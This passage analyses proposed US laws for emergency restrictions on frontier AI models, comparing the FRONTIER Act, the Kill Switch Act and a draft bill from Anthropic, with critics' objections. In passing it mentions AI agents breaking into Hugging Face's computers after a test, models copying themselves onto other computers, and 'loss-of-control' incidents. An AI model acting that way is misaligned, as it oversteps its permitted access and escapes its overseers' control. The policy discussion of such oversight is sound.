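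The bill's greatest protection for developers is a clause that makes this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose. But the clause covers only models above the computing threshold, and only restrictions based on that kind of risk. The department could still send an is-informed letter about a smaller model, or argue that its concern was foreign espionage.

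The Kill Switch Act requires a more definite event but provides fewer safeguards. The developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the petition fails. Orders have no expiry date. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires an incident to have already occurred. The government probably could not have used the Act in June, when the complaint was that users could get round a model's safeguards.

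The bill's definition of an incident covers any "loss-of-control scenario", which includes any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. That could describe a fairly harmless error. But the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the attack on Hugging Face was not covered because it began in a test. The government would reply that testing ends when agents break into somebody else's computers, but the bill should settle this expressly.

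Anthropic's draft protects developers most. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Other federal officials could not suspend a model, and state courts could not do so on grounds of catastrophic risk. These limits would probably prevent the kind of injunction Public Citizen is seeking in San Francisco.

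Requiring a judge's approval first strongly protects against retaliation. It may be too slow if a model is already copying itself onto other computers, although federal judges can rule on urgent requests within hours. Under American wiretap law, the Attorney General can authorise foreign intelligence surveillance immediately in an emergency but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar compromise would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model at once but would involve a judge long before the FRONTIER Act would.

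*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation in November. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

This goes further than his company's October draft, which would allow the government to block only a model's release or use. Unlike an emergency order, the waiting period would apply without anybody finding an imminent danger. Developers could plan for it more easily, but only if the statute explained what makes a model "much stronger".

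### Too weak, or written for the industry

Many safety advocates think the proposals do too little. A safety group made this complaint about the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act, and one of the Act's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, called the Act "not perfect" in Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). Anthropic's draft provoked much more anger. It would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that these self-certified evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

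Anthropic told lawmakers that the wording on state laws in its draft AI safety bill was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that some of the company's ideas were too new to put into legal language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this explanation and replies that circulating a bill means asking for what is in it.

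Other critics suspect *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) says Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

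The suspicion is reasonable when a company privately gives legislators a draft of the law that will govern it. But the FRONTIER Act does not fit the theory very well, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, and a start-up would face far fewer duties. Both criticisms can also be right about the same bill, since rules may be too lax to restrain the largest companies and still be costly for their smaller rivals.

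The Center for American Progress wants Congress to be able to override any restriction on a model, whichever power officials used to impose it. This would be difficult because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by a vote of one chamber. By the same reasoning, Congress would have to pass a new law, which the president could veto. Congress would have more control if every order expired after a few months unless Congress voted to extend it. None of the three texts is known to include such a rule.

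Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in committee, and neither it nor the Kill Switch Act appears to have had a floor vote. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Semafor reported that the only bill with a realistic chance of passing before then was an unpublished one from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats.

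In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the next Congress to want heavier regulation but to face a possible presidential veto. Londono recommends light-touch regulation. A veto is a particular problem for the FRONTIER Act's clause on exclusive powers, because President Trump would have to sign away some of his own freedom to act against AI companies, or two thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto.
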